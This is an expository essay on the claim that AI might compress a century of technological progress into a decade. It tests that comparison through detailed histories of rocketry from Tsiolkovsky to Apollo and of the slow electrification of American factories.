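# The twentieth century as a measure of how fast AI might change the world

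## What the comparison with the twentieth century claims

Forecasters who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up research often compare the result with the twentieth century. They think AI could bring about as much technological change in ten years as the world saw in the past hundred. The comparison gives a rough sense of scale, since most people know something of how life in 1900 differed from life in 2000. But it leaves open, among other things, which hundred years the forecaster means and what sort of change counts.

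The life of the American aviator Charles Lindbergh spans a familiar part of that change. He was born in 1902, a year before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. In May 1927 he flew solo and nonstop from New York to Paris, and a month later he had dinner at Orville Wright's house in Dayton, Ohio. On 16 July 1969 he watched the launch of Apollo 11, the mission that put the first people on the Moon, as the personal guest of its commander, Neil Armstrong. Wade Roush tells this story in his 2019 Scientific American column, *Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly*, and calls Lindbergh the "living link" between Wright and Armstrong.

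Eyewitness evidence suggests that Charles Lindbergh attended the launch of Apollo 11 in 1969, though space enthusiasts have argued about it. The astronaut Jim Lovell, in Astronomy's *Jim Lovell in his own words* (2015), recalled being on the beach with Lindbergh as the rocket lifted off. Lovell can hardly have confused this with the launch of Apollo 8, which Lindbergh also attended, because Lovell was on the Apollo 8 crew. Simmons (2019), in *Apollo 11 launch VIPs included LBJ, Johnny Carson, Lindbergh*, also places Lindbergh among the guests. However, in a thread that LM-12 (2014) opened on the forum collectSPACE, *Charles Lindbergh's attendance at Apollo 8 launch*, one member wrote that Lindbergh was invited to Apollo 11 but stayed away. Armstrong told interviewers for NASA (2001) that he had met Lindbergh several times and admired him enormously as a pilot.

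In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use a century of progress as a unit of measurement. Both are researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They list what the world discovered and built between 1925 and 2025, from penicillin to the internet, and ask the reader to imagine it all happening in the ten years after 1925. On that schedule, people first walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Lindbergh, who was 67 at the real Apollo launch, would have been 27. They argue that AI will probably deliver, within a decade, as much progress as the world would make by 2125 at the last century's average pace. The decade begins once AI can do the work of human researchers. This starting point is easy to miss. *2025 in AI predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pinned the forecast to 2035, ten years after publication, and a commenter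 questioned why.

Forecasters use the word *takeoff* for the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to a dominant one. In one possible takeoff, a century of progress happens in ten years.

### Four questions in one comparison

The phrase "a century of change" combines four questions: how far the best technology advanced, how widely it spread, how much measured output grew, and how the change felt to the people living through it.

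Lindbergh's story is mostly about how far the best technology advanced. Paris is about 3,600 miles from New York, and the Moon is about 240,000 miles from the Earth. *Two Generations of Flight and One Historic Mission* (Hancock, 2018) describes Lindbergh's visit to the crew of Apollo 8 before their flight around the Moon in December 1968. He told the astronauts that he had measured his route with a piece of string on a globe and worked out his fuel from that. When they told him that their rocket would burn 20 tons of fuel a second, he replied that in its first second it would burn ten times as much as he had used on his whole flight to Paris. Distances and fuel loads like these describe *frontier performance*, the best result anyone has achieved with a technology, however few people use it.

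Very few people used the technology that took astronauts to the Moon. Three men flew on Apollo 11. NASA's *50 Years Ago* reports that about a million people watched from the beaches of Florida and more than 500 million on television, so the technology that had reached the public by 1969 was television. Economists call the spread of a technology from first working use to common use *diffusion*, and it can lag far behind invention. Inventors had electric motors working in the late 1800s, but Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* recounts that the motors took about another fifty years to transform factory production. To get the benefit, a factory owner had to redesign the building and the machines in it, because replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor was not enough.

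Electricity is the standard example of a *general-purpose technology*, one that spreads through most industries and prompts further inventions in them. The diffusion of such a technology is hard to date because people keep finding new uses for it. A new technology also doesn't always replace the old one. Roots of Progress cites an 1860 agricultural census which found that railways had increased the number and value of horses. Trains covered the long distances, but people still needed horses to get to and from the railway.

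*World output* is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Its *growth rate* is the percentage by which it rises from one year to the next, and its *doubling time* is the number of years it takes to double at that rate. The doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so at 2% a year, output doubles in about 35 years. At that rate, an economy that produces $100 of goods this year produces $102 next year and $104.04 the year after, since the second 2% applies to the larger sum. After 35 years, it produces $199.99.

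The 70 comes from the equation for doubling time. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles after *T* years, where (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2. For small *g*, *T* is roughly 0.69/*g*, or about 70 divided by the growth rate in percent. The approximation gets worse as growth gets faster. An economy growing at 100% a year doubles in exactly one year, while the rule gives 0.7 years. Ordinary growth is far slower than that, but discussions of AI do consider such rates. By the AI researcher Paul Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling.

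Output can also grow for reasons that have little to do with invention, such as a larger workforce, so economists try to separate the sources of growth. Suppose a country has 10% more workers, using 10% more machinery and buildings, and produces 15% more. The extra labour and capital account for about ten of those fifteen percentage points. The remaining five or so, which they do not explain, are growth in *total factor productivity*. Economists use this remainder as a measure of technical progress, but it is a rough one because it also contains any errors in measuring output, labour or capital.

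A famous advance may barely show up in these figures. A report on AI and economic growth by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy notes that output per person grew at a constant rate over the previous eighty years. Those years include the transistor, the Moon landing and the internet, and none of them produced a lasting jump in the rate. In Apollo's case, this is partly because statisticians generally value what a government does at what it costs, so the landing entered American output as wages and hardware, with nothing added for being the first. The report also offers a less dismissive reading of the steady trend. The number of researchers grew exponentially over the period, which fits models in which new ideas get harder to find. On this reading, it took a fast-growing research effort to keep growth steady.

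How the change felt is the hardest part to measure. WVTF's *Author James Hansen On 'First Man' Neil Armstrong* (2018) includes a prologue in which Hansen, Armstrong's biographer, gathered reactions to the launch of Apollo 11. A stockbroker's wife from Jacksonville, in tears, spoke of a new era in the life of man. A student camping nearby thought it was as if mankind had developed fire all over again. The commentator Eric Sevareid wondered on air what "the sky is the limit" could mean any more. Even the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy, who had marched to the site with about 150 members of the Poor People's Campaign to protest against hunger, said he was one of the proudest Americans there. None of these people could have made the trip themselves, and their homes and jobs were the same the next morning. The astronauts did not share the experience of those who watched from Earth, and after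 their return Buzz Aldrin remarked to Armstrong that they had "missed the whole thing".

Daily life since 1970 may be the opposite case, in which technology changed a great deal and people felt rather little. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University whose work Roush summarises in Scientific American, argues that all the key technologies of modern life were in place by 1970, including sanitation, electricity, highways and air travel. Computing power then grew exponentially and gave people the internet and the mobile phone, but Gordon thinks that in most other ways life in a developed country looked and felt the same in 2019 as it had in 1979 or 1989. People who remember life before mobile phones may disagree. If he is right, computing advanced enormously at the frontier and reached nearly everyone in rich countries, but it neither kept growth at its earlier pace nor made life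 feel very different. Apollo was also a great advance at the frontier, but it moved people to tears even though hardly anyone ever used it.

Most of the events that MacAskill and Moorhouse compress into their imaginary decade are advances at the technological frontier: a first flight across the Pacific, a first atomic bomb, a millionfold rise in the number of transistors on a chip. They also distinguish a *technology explosion*, a large and sustained increase in the rate of technological progress, from an *industrial explosion*, in which factories and robots multiply rapidly. They expect the second to follow from the first. Readers who hear "a century in a decade" may instead think of diffusion, such as a farmhouse getting electric light and a washing machine. The forecast could come true in laboratories years before anything comparable happened in houses.

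### Which hundred years

Writers date the twentieth century differently, which changes the inventions it includes. By the calendar, it ran from about 1900 to 2000. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the hundred years before their date of publication. Gordon's "special century" of fast growth runs from about 1870 to 1970. In *Slouching Tweetstorm*, the economic historian Brad DeLong prefers a "long 20th century" from 1870 to 2010, by which time growth had failed to return to its earlier average after the 2008 crisis.

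| Period | Who uses it | Edison's first power stations (1882) | First powered flight (1903) | Moon landing (1969) | iPhone (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2000 | The calendar | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1925–2025 | MacAskill and Moorhouse | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1870–1970 | Gordon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1870–2010 | DeLong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the Moon landing falls inside all four. The hundred years to 2025 leave out the beginnings of electric power and flight but include most of the decades in which ordinary people came to use them. The choice of dates therefore depends on whether a writer is thinking of when technologies were invented or when they spread.

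The dates also affect the size of the unit, because small differences in growth compound. Over a hundred years, growth of 2% a year multiplies output about seven times, and growth of 3% multiplies it about nineteen times. A forecaster who speaks of a century of progress "at the recent pace" therefore has to choose a pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse average over the whole hundred years, but on Gordon's account the pace changed partway through that period, when the special century ended in 1970 and the slowdown began. If Gordon is right, using only the years since 1970 would give a smaller unit and a less startling forecast.

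Writers can use the 42 years between Lindbergh's flight to Paris and the Moon landing to argue either that such a pace could return, and even be exceeded, or that it was exceptional. Roush tells the Lindbergh story to show how fast technology moved in the twentieth century, then argues that it has moved more slowly since. His examples include home robots and self-driving cars, which in 2019 were still disappointments or prototypes.

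## Rocketry: a fast advance that few people used

People had been firing rockets for about a thousand years, mostly as fireworks and weapons, before anyone worked out how a rocket might leave the Earth. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga, published the main result in 1903, the year of the Wright brothers' first flight. Hardly anyone read it. Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor* recounts that the tsarist authorities seized the journal because of another article in it, and that Tsiolkovsky could barely afford to print his later work. Two astronauts walked on the Moon 66 years after his article appeared, and the last astronauts to visit left about three and a half years later.

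### The rocket equation

A rocket moves by throwing gas backwards. If it throws out 1% of its mass at 3 kilometres a second, the rest of the rocket gains about 1% of that speed, or 30 metres a second. The rocket is now slightly lighter, so the next kilogram of gas adds slightly more speed. Adding up all these small gains gives Tsiolkovsky's equation:

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the total speed the rocket can gain, *v*ₑ is the speed at which gas leaves the engine, ln is the natural logarithm, *m*₀ is the rocket's mass with full tanks, and *m*₁ is its mass once the propellant (fuel plus oxygen) has run out. The ratio *m*₀/*m*₁ is called the *mass ratio*. The equation leaves out gravity and air resistance, so engineers allow for both by adding to the speed the rocket needs.

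A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second. Allowing another 1.6 kilometres a second for gravity and air resistance, the rocket needs a Δ*v* of about 9.4 kilometres a second. If it burns kerosene with liquid oxygen and the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres a second, ln(*m*₀/*m*₁) is 9.4/3, or 3.13, and the mass ratio is about 23. This means that 22 of every 23 tonnes on the launch pad are propellant, and the remaining tonne has to include the engines, tanks and cargo.

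Doubling the speed a rocket must reach squares the mass ratio it needs, so reaching orbit is much harder than a short flight into the upper atmosphere. Doubling the exhaust speed reduces the required mass ratio to its square root. In a 1950 newspaper article, *Exploring the Solar System*, the astronomer Hoyle called exhaust speed the one overwhelming factor in a rocket's performance.

| Propellants | Rocket that used them | Exhaust speed (km/s, approximate) | Mass ratio needed for orbit |
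|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol and oxygen | V-2 | 2.1 | 88 |
| Kerosene and oxygen | R-7; Saturn V, first stage | 3.0 | 23 |
| Hydrogen and oxygen | Saturn V, upper stages | 4.1 | 10 |

Better fuel was not enough by itself. To reach orbit without dropping any stages, a 100-tonne kerosene rocket would have to burn 95.6 tonnes of propellant, leaving 4.4 tonnes. If its tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as its propellant, they alone weigh 9.6 tonnes, so it can't reach orbit even with no cargo.

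If the same rocket is split into two stages that each supply half the speed, the first burns 79.1 tonnes of propellant, then drops its 7.9 tonnes of empty hardware. Without that weight, the remaining 13 tonnes can deliver about 1.7 tonnes of cargo to orbit. If the second stage burns hydrogen instead of kerosene, the cargo rises to about 3.2 tonnes, though the real gain is smaller because hydrogen needs bulkier tanks. Tsiolkovsky suggested hydrogen and oxygen in 1903, but liquid hydrogen boils at −253°C, and engineers didn't successfully fly a rocket stage on it until the 1960s.

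### From Auburn to the Moon

Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts, began working on rockets without knowing of Tsiolkovsky. On 16 March 1926, in Auburn, he launched the first rocket to burn liquid fuel. According to Pillar to Post (2017), a blog that reprints a NASA caption, the rocket flew for 2.5 seconds, climbed 41 feet and landed 184 feet away. Goddard did not announce the flight for ten years, according to Smithsonian magazine.

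In 1930, Lindbergh persuaded the Guggenheim Foundation to support Goddard, according to Launius and Coopersmith's *Goddard and the 1920s space craze*. Goddard used the $183,500 grant to move his work to New Mexico, but he told others little about it. When Frank Malina, a student building rockets at Caltech, visited in 1936, Goddard showed him only some hardware. Launius and Coopersmith think nobody can know how much this secrecy slowed rocketry.

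The German army had far more money. Its V-2, which burned alcohol and liquid oxygen, first flew successfully in October 1942 and could carry a one-tonne warhead about 200 miles. Germany fired thousands of them, mainly at London and Antwerp. *Operation Backfire*, in the London Review of Books, reports that British officers who tested captured V-2s after the war found them hopelessly inaccurate by artillery standards. The Americans and the Soviets hired or captured many of the engineers and kept building rockets.

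In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first missile that could reach another continent. Two months later, on 4 October, an R-7 put the satellite Sputnik 1 into orbit. A version with an extra stage carried Yuri Gagarin around the Earth on 12 April 1961. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. The crew of Apollo 17, the sixth and last mission to land people there, left the Moon on 14 December 1972.

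People landed on the Moon 43 years after Goddard's 1926 rocket flight, at a distance about 31 million times the height his rocket reached. Twelve people have walked there.

### What informed people expected

Writers often use two quotations to show that experts failed to foresee this. Both are real, but the usual versions contain important errors.

In January 1920 the Smithsonian Institution released a treatise in which Goddard calculated, as a theoretical exercise, that an unmanned multistage rocket could reach the Moon. Newspapers covered it eagerly, and Clark University keeps a collection of the headlines, including "Modern Jules Verne Invents Rocket to Reach Moon". On 13 January the New York Times ran an editorial titled "A Severe Strain on Credulity", which people now remember as a declaration that space travel was impossible.

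The blog post *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums* includes the editorial's full text. The editorial writer began by calling Goddard's rocket "practicable, and therefore promising" as a way to reach the upper atmosphere. The writer wrongly thought that exhaust needs air to push against, and that a rocket therefore couldn't gain speed after leaving the atmosphere. But the writer also accepted that a rocket travelling fast enough before that point "may reach the moon".

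The famous insult was sarcastic. The writer said it would be "absurd" to claim that Goddard did not understand action and reaction, then added that he "only seems to lack the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". Smithsonian magazine's quotation omits "absurd", so the insult reads as a direct accusation.

The physics was wrong even by the standards of 1920. The gas pushes on the rocket from inside the engine, and outside air only gets in the way. Goddard had shown in 1916 that a rocket works in a vacuum. Launius and Coopersmith also describe a letter to the Times from Rear Admiral William Sims, who remembered his professor at the Naval Academy hanging a large water bottle on its side from the ceiling and pulling the cork. The bottle recoiled several inches. Sims wrote that a rocket would climb in a vacuum for the same reason that a gun fired there would kick.

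The Times published its correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 took off. Elm Tree Forge (2009), a personal blog, gives a longer version of the wording than most sources, in which further work had "confirmed the findings of Isaac Newton in the 17th Century" and rockets could function in a vacuum. The editors did not mention Apollo 11, as Gizmodo points out. They corrected only the error about vacuums, and the 1920 writer had not claimed that the Moon was out of reach.

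The second quotation comes from Richard Woolley, who held Britain's most senior title in astronomy, Astronomer Royal, and called space travel "bilge" in 1956. Dworetsky, of University College London, gave these details in a letter to Times Higher Education, correcting the popular story that the Astronomer Royal announced "space travel is bunk" a few weeks before Sputnik. People often attribute the remark to Woolley's predecessor, Harold Spencer Jones, but Reuters' *Interplanetary Travel* quotes Spencer Jones's view that such travel was, scientifically and technically, "a practical possibility". Hansard's *Inter-planetary travel* records a member of Parliament citing the same opinion to ministers in January 1953.

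Woolley was speaking to reporters at London Airport, where he had just landed to take up the post. Accounts of his words differ:

- In Time's *Science* section, he answers a question about the prospects for interplanetary travel with "It's utter bilge", doubts that anybody will put up the money, and asks what good it would do.
- Pharos (1956), a columnist who wrote in The Spectator that week, has him dismissing "all this talk of interplanetary travel".
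- Dworetsky has "all this writing about space travel", followed by a remark that going to the Moon would cost as much as a major war.

Two people who had heard Woolley on the radio also remembered "all this talk" and the comparison with a war. If they remembered correctly, he was complaining at least partly about the excited press coverage. His estimate of the cost was good, since Apollo cost the United States about $25 billion at the time and the Korean War had cost it about $30 billion. Dworetsky thinks Woolley's only failure of vision was to assume that no government would spend so much for prestige.

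That is a little generous, because in a 1936 review of P. E. Cleator's book *Rockets Through Space*, Woolley had called the idea "essentially unpractical" on technical grounds. He argued that even the most powerful chemical fuel can't lift its own mass out of the Earth's gravity. This is true, but a rocket doesn't need to lift all its fuel that far. It burns most of the fuel near the ground and leaves the exhaust behind, which is what the mass ratio describes.

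Other informed people had changed their minds by then. In May 1957, a Spectator reviewer wrote in *Going Up* that almost everyone now accepted ideas that had seemed eccentric eight or ten years earlier, and put Woolley, the Astronomer Royal, in the "crackpot fringe". Disagreement this late may be normal. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) noticed that experts on the laser, penicillin and the atomic bomb also disagreed about what would work until somebody did it, though he stresses that he has not tested the pattern rigorously. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known, makes Woolley look more foolish than he was.

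### How far ahead of the trend

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technology for clues about AI, has a method for measuring how unusual a fast advance like rocketry's is. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the group looked for sudden jumps in 38 measures of technological progress, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings. For each measure, the researchers gathered the records over time and extended the past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve. They then calculated how many years the trend would have needed to reach each new record. If a speed record had been rising by one knot a year and then rose by 100 knots at once, the jump would equal about a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace called a jump *robust* if she judged it to be clearly outside any plausible reading of the earlier trend.

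Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a hundred years, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated in 2020, counts another 53 that were smaller or less certain. Three of the ten involve flight or projectiles. One is the Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War to shell Paris from 75 miles away. It sent shells 25 miles up when the previous record was about one mile. The others are the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, by John Alcock and Arthur Brown in 1919, and the R-7. (The remaining seven range from an Egyptian pyramid to nuclear weapons.)

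AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* gives the figures for the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic. These are the jumps since 1880:

| Year | Vehicle | Speed (knots) | Size of jump (years of earlier progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | *Oregon*, a steamship | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Alcock and Brown's bomber | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
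| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1957 | R-7 missile | about 10,000 | about 500 |

Lindbergh's 1927 flight is missing because he crossed more slowly than Alcock and Brown had eight years earlier.

Much of the 500-year jump comes from the way the measure works. A missile coasts without power for most of its flight, so it has to leave fast to go far. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. Slower missiles couldn't make the crossing and so didn't count, which meant the first one to qualify was bound to beat the record by a wide margin. Engineers had been improving rockets for three decades by then, and Grace thinks someone who watched the speed of rockets catching up with that of planes could have predicted the jump.

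The rest of the study gives more reasons for caution. About a third of the measures had at least one large robust jump, but people had suggested many of them to AI Impacts because they expected jumps, so the share across all technology is probably lower. On average, large robust jumps accounted for about 14% of the total progress in a measure. Grace also found more jumps in single features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of overall performance. For example, nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful than TNT for their weight, but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power.

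Until 1957, bombs and people could cross the Atlantic at roughly the same top speed. Missiles then cut a bomb's journey time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, but passengers still travelled by plane. Concorde, the fastest airliner to carry passengers across the Atlantic, cruised at little more than a tenth of the speed of the R-7 missile and stopped flying in 2003.

### Public support for Apollo

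Most Americans did not think Apollo was worth the money, despite the crowds on the Florida beaches. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, collected polls from the 1960s onwards and found only one exception, at the time of the first landing in July 1969, when 53% said it was worth the money.

Pollsters also asked whether the government should pay to send astronauts to the Moon. More people opposed this than supported it almost every time, including in July 1967 and April 1970, and Launius found majority support only in October 1965. Marginal Revolution's *American public opinion toward the space program* (2012) puts the only majority for funding around Apollo 11, but it seems to mix up the two questions. In the summer of 1965, a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget and 16% wanted to raise it. Three and a half years later, a few months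 before the landing, 40% wanted to cut it and 14% wanted to raise it.

So support fell after 1969, but it was already low. Attention may have fallen faster. In April 1970, nine months after the first landing, no American television network carried the live broadcast that the Apollo 13 crew made shortly before an oxygen tank exploded. Launius compares the programme at its end in December 1972 to "a limping marathoner". In a 1969 Gallup poll, 53% of Americans opposed the next step, an attempt to land people on Mars, and 39% favoured it.

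Launius warns that answers about funding depend heavily on how pollsters word the question. He also reports that since 1965 about 80% of the public has usually been content with roughly the existing level of space spending. But his figures contain no evidence that voters had demanded the Moon landing.

### Why it stopped

Launius concludes that American leaders chose Apollo for Cold War political reasons, as a substitute for military confrontation with the Soviet Union. Once the United States had won the race, most of the reason to pay for it was gone. NASA's share of federal spending fell from a peak of over 4% in 1966 to about 1% by 1975, and the agency cancelled its last three planned Moon landings. Other governments had never thought human spaceflight worthwhile. Hansard's *Space exploration* records a British minister telling Parliament in December 1961, eight months after Gagarin's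 flight, that the scientific benefits of putting people into space would not justify the expense.

Further progress was harder to make cheaply because hydrogen and oxygen already give close to the fastest exhaust that practical chemical fuels allow. Engineers could not expect another improvement like the one from the V-2 to the Saturn V, so they had to make launches cheaper instead. The first big attempt, NASA's Space Shuttle, failed to do this. It flew from 1981 to 2011 and was partly reusable, but over its lifetime it cost roughly $50,000 for each kilogram it could carry to orbit.

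The price of a launch kept private teams from sending rovers they had already built to the Moon. In 2007 the XPRIZE Foundation offered $30 million in prizes for private teams that could land a rover there. Roush reports in Scientific American that the foundation extended the contest four times and gave up in 2018. Five teams had built rovers, but all of them had trouble raising the money for a launch.

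Launch costs have since fallen considerably. SpaceX landed a first-stage booster after an orbital launch in 2015 and began reusing boosters in 2017. By the mid-2020s, its advertised price for a Falcon 9 launch was roughly $3,000 to $4,000 per kilogram to low orbit. That is still expensive for most purposes, and the improvement came more than forty years after the last Moon landing.

Crewed flights towards the Moon resumed only in 2026, with NASA's Artemis II. NASA planned for four astronauts to fly around the Moon and back without landing, roughly repeating Apollo 8's 1968 flight. As of October 2026, nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. The public seems to support crewed spaceflight more than it did in the 1960s. Edwards-Levy's *Would you go to the moon?* reports an Ipsos poll from just after the Artemis II launch in which Americans said, by 62% to 34%, that sending people into space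 is worth the cost. That question is broader than the one about Apollo, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

Rockets eventually changed daily life through satellites, which weather forecasts, television broadcasts and phone maps rely on. These uses needed only a dependable way to put a modest load into orbit, which engineers had by the mid-1960s. They spread over the following decades, even as people stopped travelling beyond low orbit. GPS, the American satellite navigation system, did not become fully operational until 1995. Judging the importance of rocketry by its most famous achievements, the Moon landings, would miss the satellites that most people came to use.

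Rocketry therefore supports the idea that frontier performance can rise sharply within a few decades. It gives much less reason to expect that daily life will change as fast, or that the rapid gains will continue. In August 1969, two weeks after the Apollo 11 crew came home, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun presented a plan to land people on Mars in 1982, but no one has landed there yet.

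## Electrification: a slow spread that changed daily life

The history of electric power is almost the reverse of rocketry's. Inventors had the basic machines working by the 1880s, but electricity took about seventy more years to reach nearly every American home.

According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Thomas Edison built generating stations in London and New York in 1881 and was selling electricity within a year. Yet the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that only 3% of American homes, and 8% of urban ones, had electric light in 1899. David wanted to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by 1990. He pointed out that someone in 1900 was about as far from Edison's lamp as his readers were from the first microprocessors.

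The table shows how much of the power driving factory machinery came from electric motors and how many homes had electric service. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives the factory figures, and the US Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States* gives the home figures from 1920 onwards.

| Year | Factory drive | Non-farm homes | Farm homes | All homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
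| 1899 | under 5% | 8% (urban only) | – | 3% |
| 1920 | 53% (in 1919) | 47% | 2% | 35% |
| 1930 | 78% (in 1929) | 85% | 10% | 68% |
| 1940 | – | 91% | 33% | 79% |
| 1950 | – | 97% | 78% | 94% |

Farms were about a generation behind. It took them until 1945 to reach the share that other homes had reached in 1920.

Edison's other station was in Britain, but the country electrified more slowly at first. Many small local companies sold electricity, and Parliament did not create a central board until 1926. Most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) report that by the end of the 1930s British manufacturers had electrified about as fully as American ones. They suggest that a latecomer can move faster because it can copy methods that the pioneer had to work out.

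In *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2002) looked instead at electricity use per factory worker. By that measure, Britain in 1938 had only reached the American level of the early 1920s. Both findings can be right, because a factory can run entirely on electricity and still have few machines. British homes lagged too, with roughly a third still without a supply in 1939.

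### From one engine to a motor for every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts ran from these *line shafts* to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. Belts to the upper storeys passed through holes in the floors, and fire could spread through these holes. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Devine collected estimates that turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. When a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

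The shafts also determined the factory's layout. Machines had to stand in rows beneath them, and owners built upwards to keep the machines close to the engine. A half-finished part might cross the building several times, because the next machine it needed had to go where there was shafting to drive it.

The first factory owners to use electricity did little more than replace the steam engine with a large motor, which turned the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. The owners gained cheap power from a dam upriver, but the mill worked much as before. Steam was usually still cheaper for a large factory without such a dam nearby.

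In the 1890s some factory owners began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement engineers called *group drive*. In 1893 a cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, ordered 17 motors of 65 horsepower each, choosing the most expensive bid it received. The motors hung from the ceiling, took up no floor space and gave off no sparks, which mattered in air full of lint. With group drive, a manager could stop one department while another worked overtime. Architects could add wings to a factory without running belts around corners.

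Group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of a factory's coal. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so saving a quarter of it reduced total costs by less than 1%.

The last step was *unit drive*, in which every machine has its own motor. This looked wasteful because each motor had to be large enough for its machine's full load. Suppose ten machines each need five horsepower at full load but average one. A single ten-horsepower motor can drive the group at its average load, while ten separate motors need fifty horsepower between them. Devine reports that unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, and most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines.

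In return, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved in a line from one end of the factory to the other. Roofs no longer had to hold up tons of shafting, so buildings could be lighter and have a single storey. Overhead cranes could travel where the belts had been. The rooms were brighter and cleaner without shafts dripping oil. Workers could control the speed of each machine more precisely, and a motor failure stopped only one machine.

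In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. They often reported 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were early adopters describing their own decisions to other engineers, so the typical gain may have been smaller. But even a 5% gain would have been worth far more than the coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the old system.

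### Why productivity rose late

Devine sets the spread of electric motors beside the economist John Kendrick's figures for American manufacturing. The two productivity columns here use 1879 as 100:

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

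The electric share rose by about as much between 1909 and 1919 as in the following decade. Output per hour rose by only 12% in the first decade and by 72% in the second, while output per unit of capital fell by 18% and then rose by about half. If replacing steam with electricity had been enough to raise productivity, productivity growth should have been much more similar in the two decades.

Devine's explanation is that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which system factories used, so he infers the date from other evidence. Engineers were still recommending group drive for many purposes in 1926, toolmakers were slow to redesign their machines around motors, and cheap electricity from power companies came late. Manufacturers bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919.

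Many owners also had working factories already. Replacing one made sense only if the new plant would save enough to repay its whole price, because the old one was already paid for and had only to cover its running costs. David and Wright think this caused much of the delay. One shoe factory in Maine kept an electric motor turning its line shafts until 1962. New factories also required people who knew how to design them. David argues, in a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, that engineers had to work out the details for many kinds of plant in many places.

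Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after three decades of growth below 1% a year. David and Wright credit electricity with only part of this change and also point to the labour market. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than they had been ten years earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour, which electrification helped them do, and to keep the reliable workers that electrified factories needed.

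### How well the account has held up

Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, reports that earlier studies, including David's, credit electricity with a quarter to a half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity in the 1920s.

Some economists doubt that any one technology deserves so much credit. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 4323* (2023) quotes Richard Langlois, who notes that productivity growth in the 1920s was spread across many sectors. He thinks America's tolerance for *creative destruction*, in which new firms and methods drive out old ones, may explain this better than electricity or the car. David and Wright, however, found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, and they would expect such broad gains from a technology that nearly all factories could use.

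Breadth alone can't distinguish between the two causes, because both would produce it. David and Wright's more specific evidence is that output per unit of capital rose more in the industries that electrified more. Langlois's explanation does not obviously predict this, although well-run industries might have both electrified more and got more output from their capital.

The date of the surge is also less certain than it appears from Kendrick's figures. Ristuccia and Solomou used a statistical filter to separate the long-run trend in output per worker from booms and slumps. They date the American acceleration from about 1906 and treat part of the growth in the 1920s as an ordinary boom. If they are right, the gains began while group drive was still common. Britain and Japan electrified ten to fifteen years later than the United States, and their productivity growth also sped up later. Germany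 electrified at about the same time as Britain, but its productivity growth did not speed up lastingly. Ristuccia and Solomou attribute this to war, economic crisis and a heavily regulated economy.

*Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, by Ristuccia and Solomou, later added France to the comparison and found no general boost to productivity from electric power. This makes it harder to treat the American surge as the normal result of electrification.

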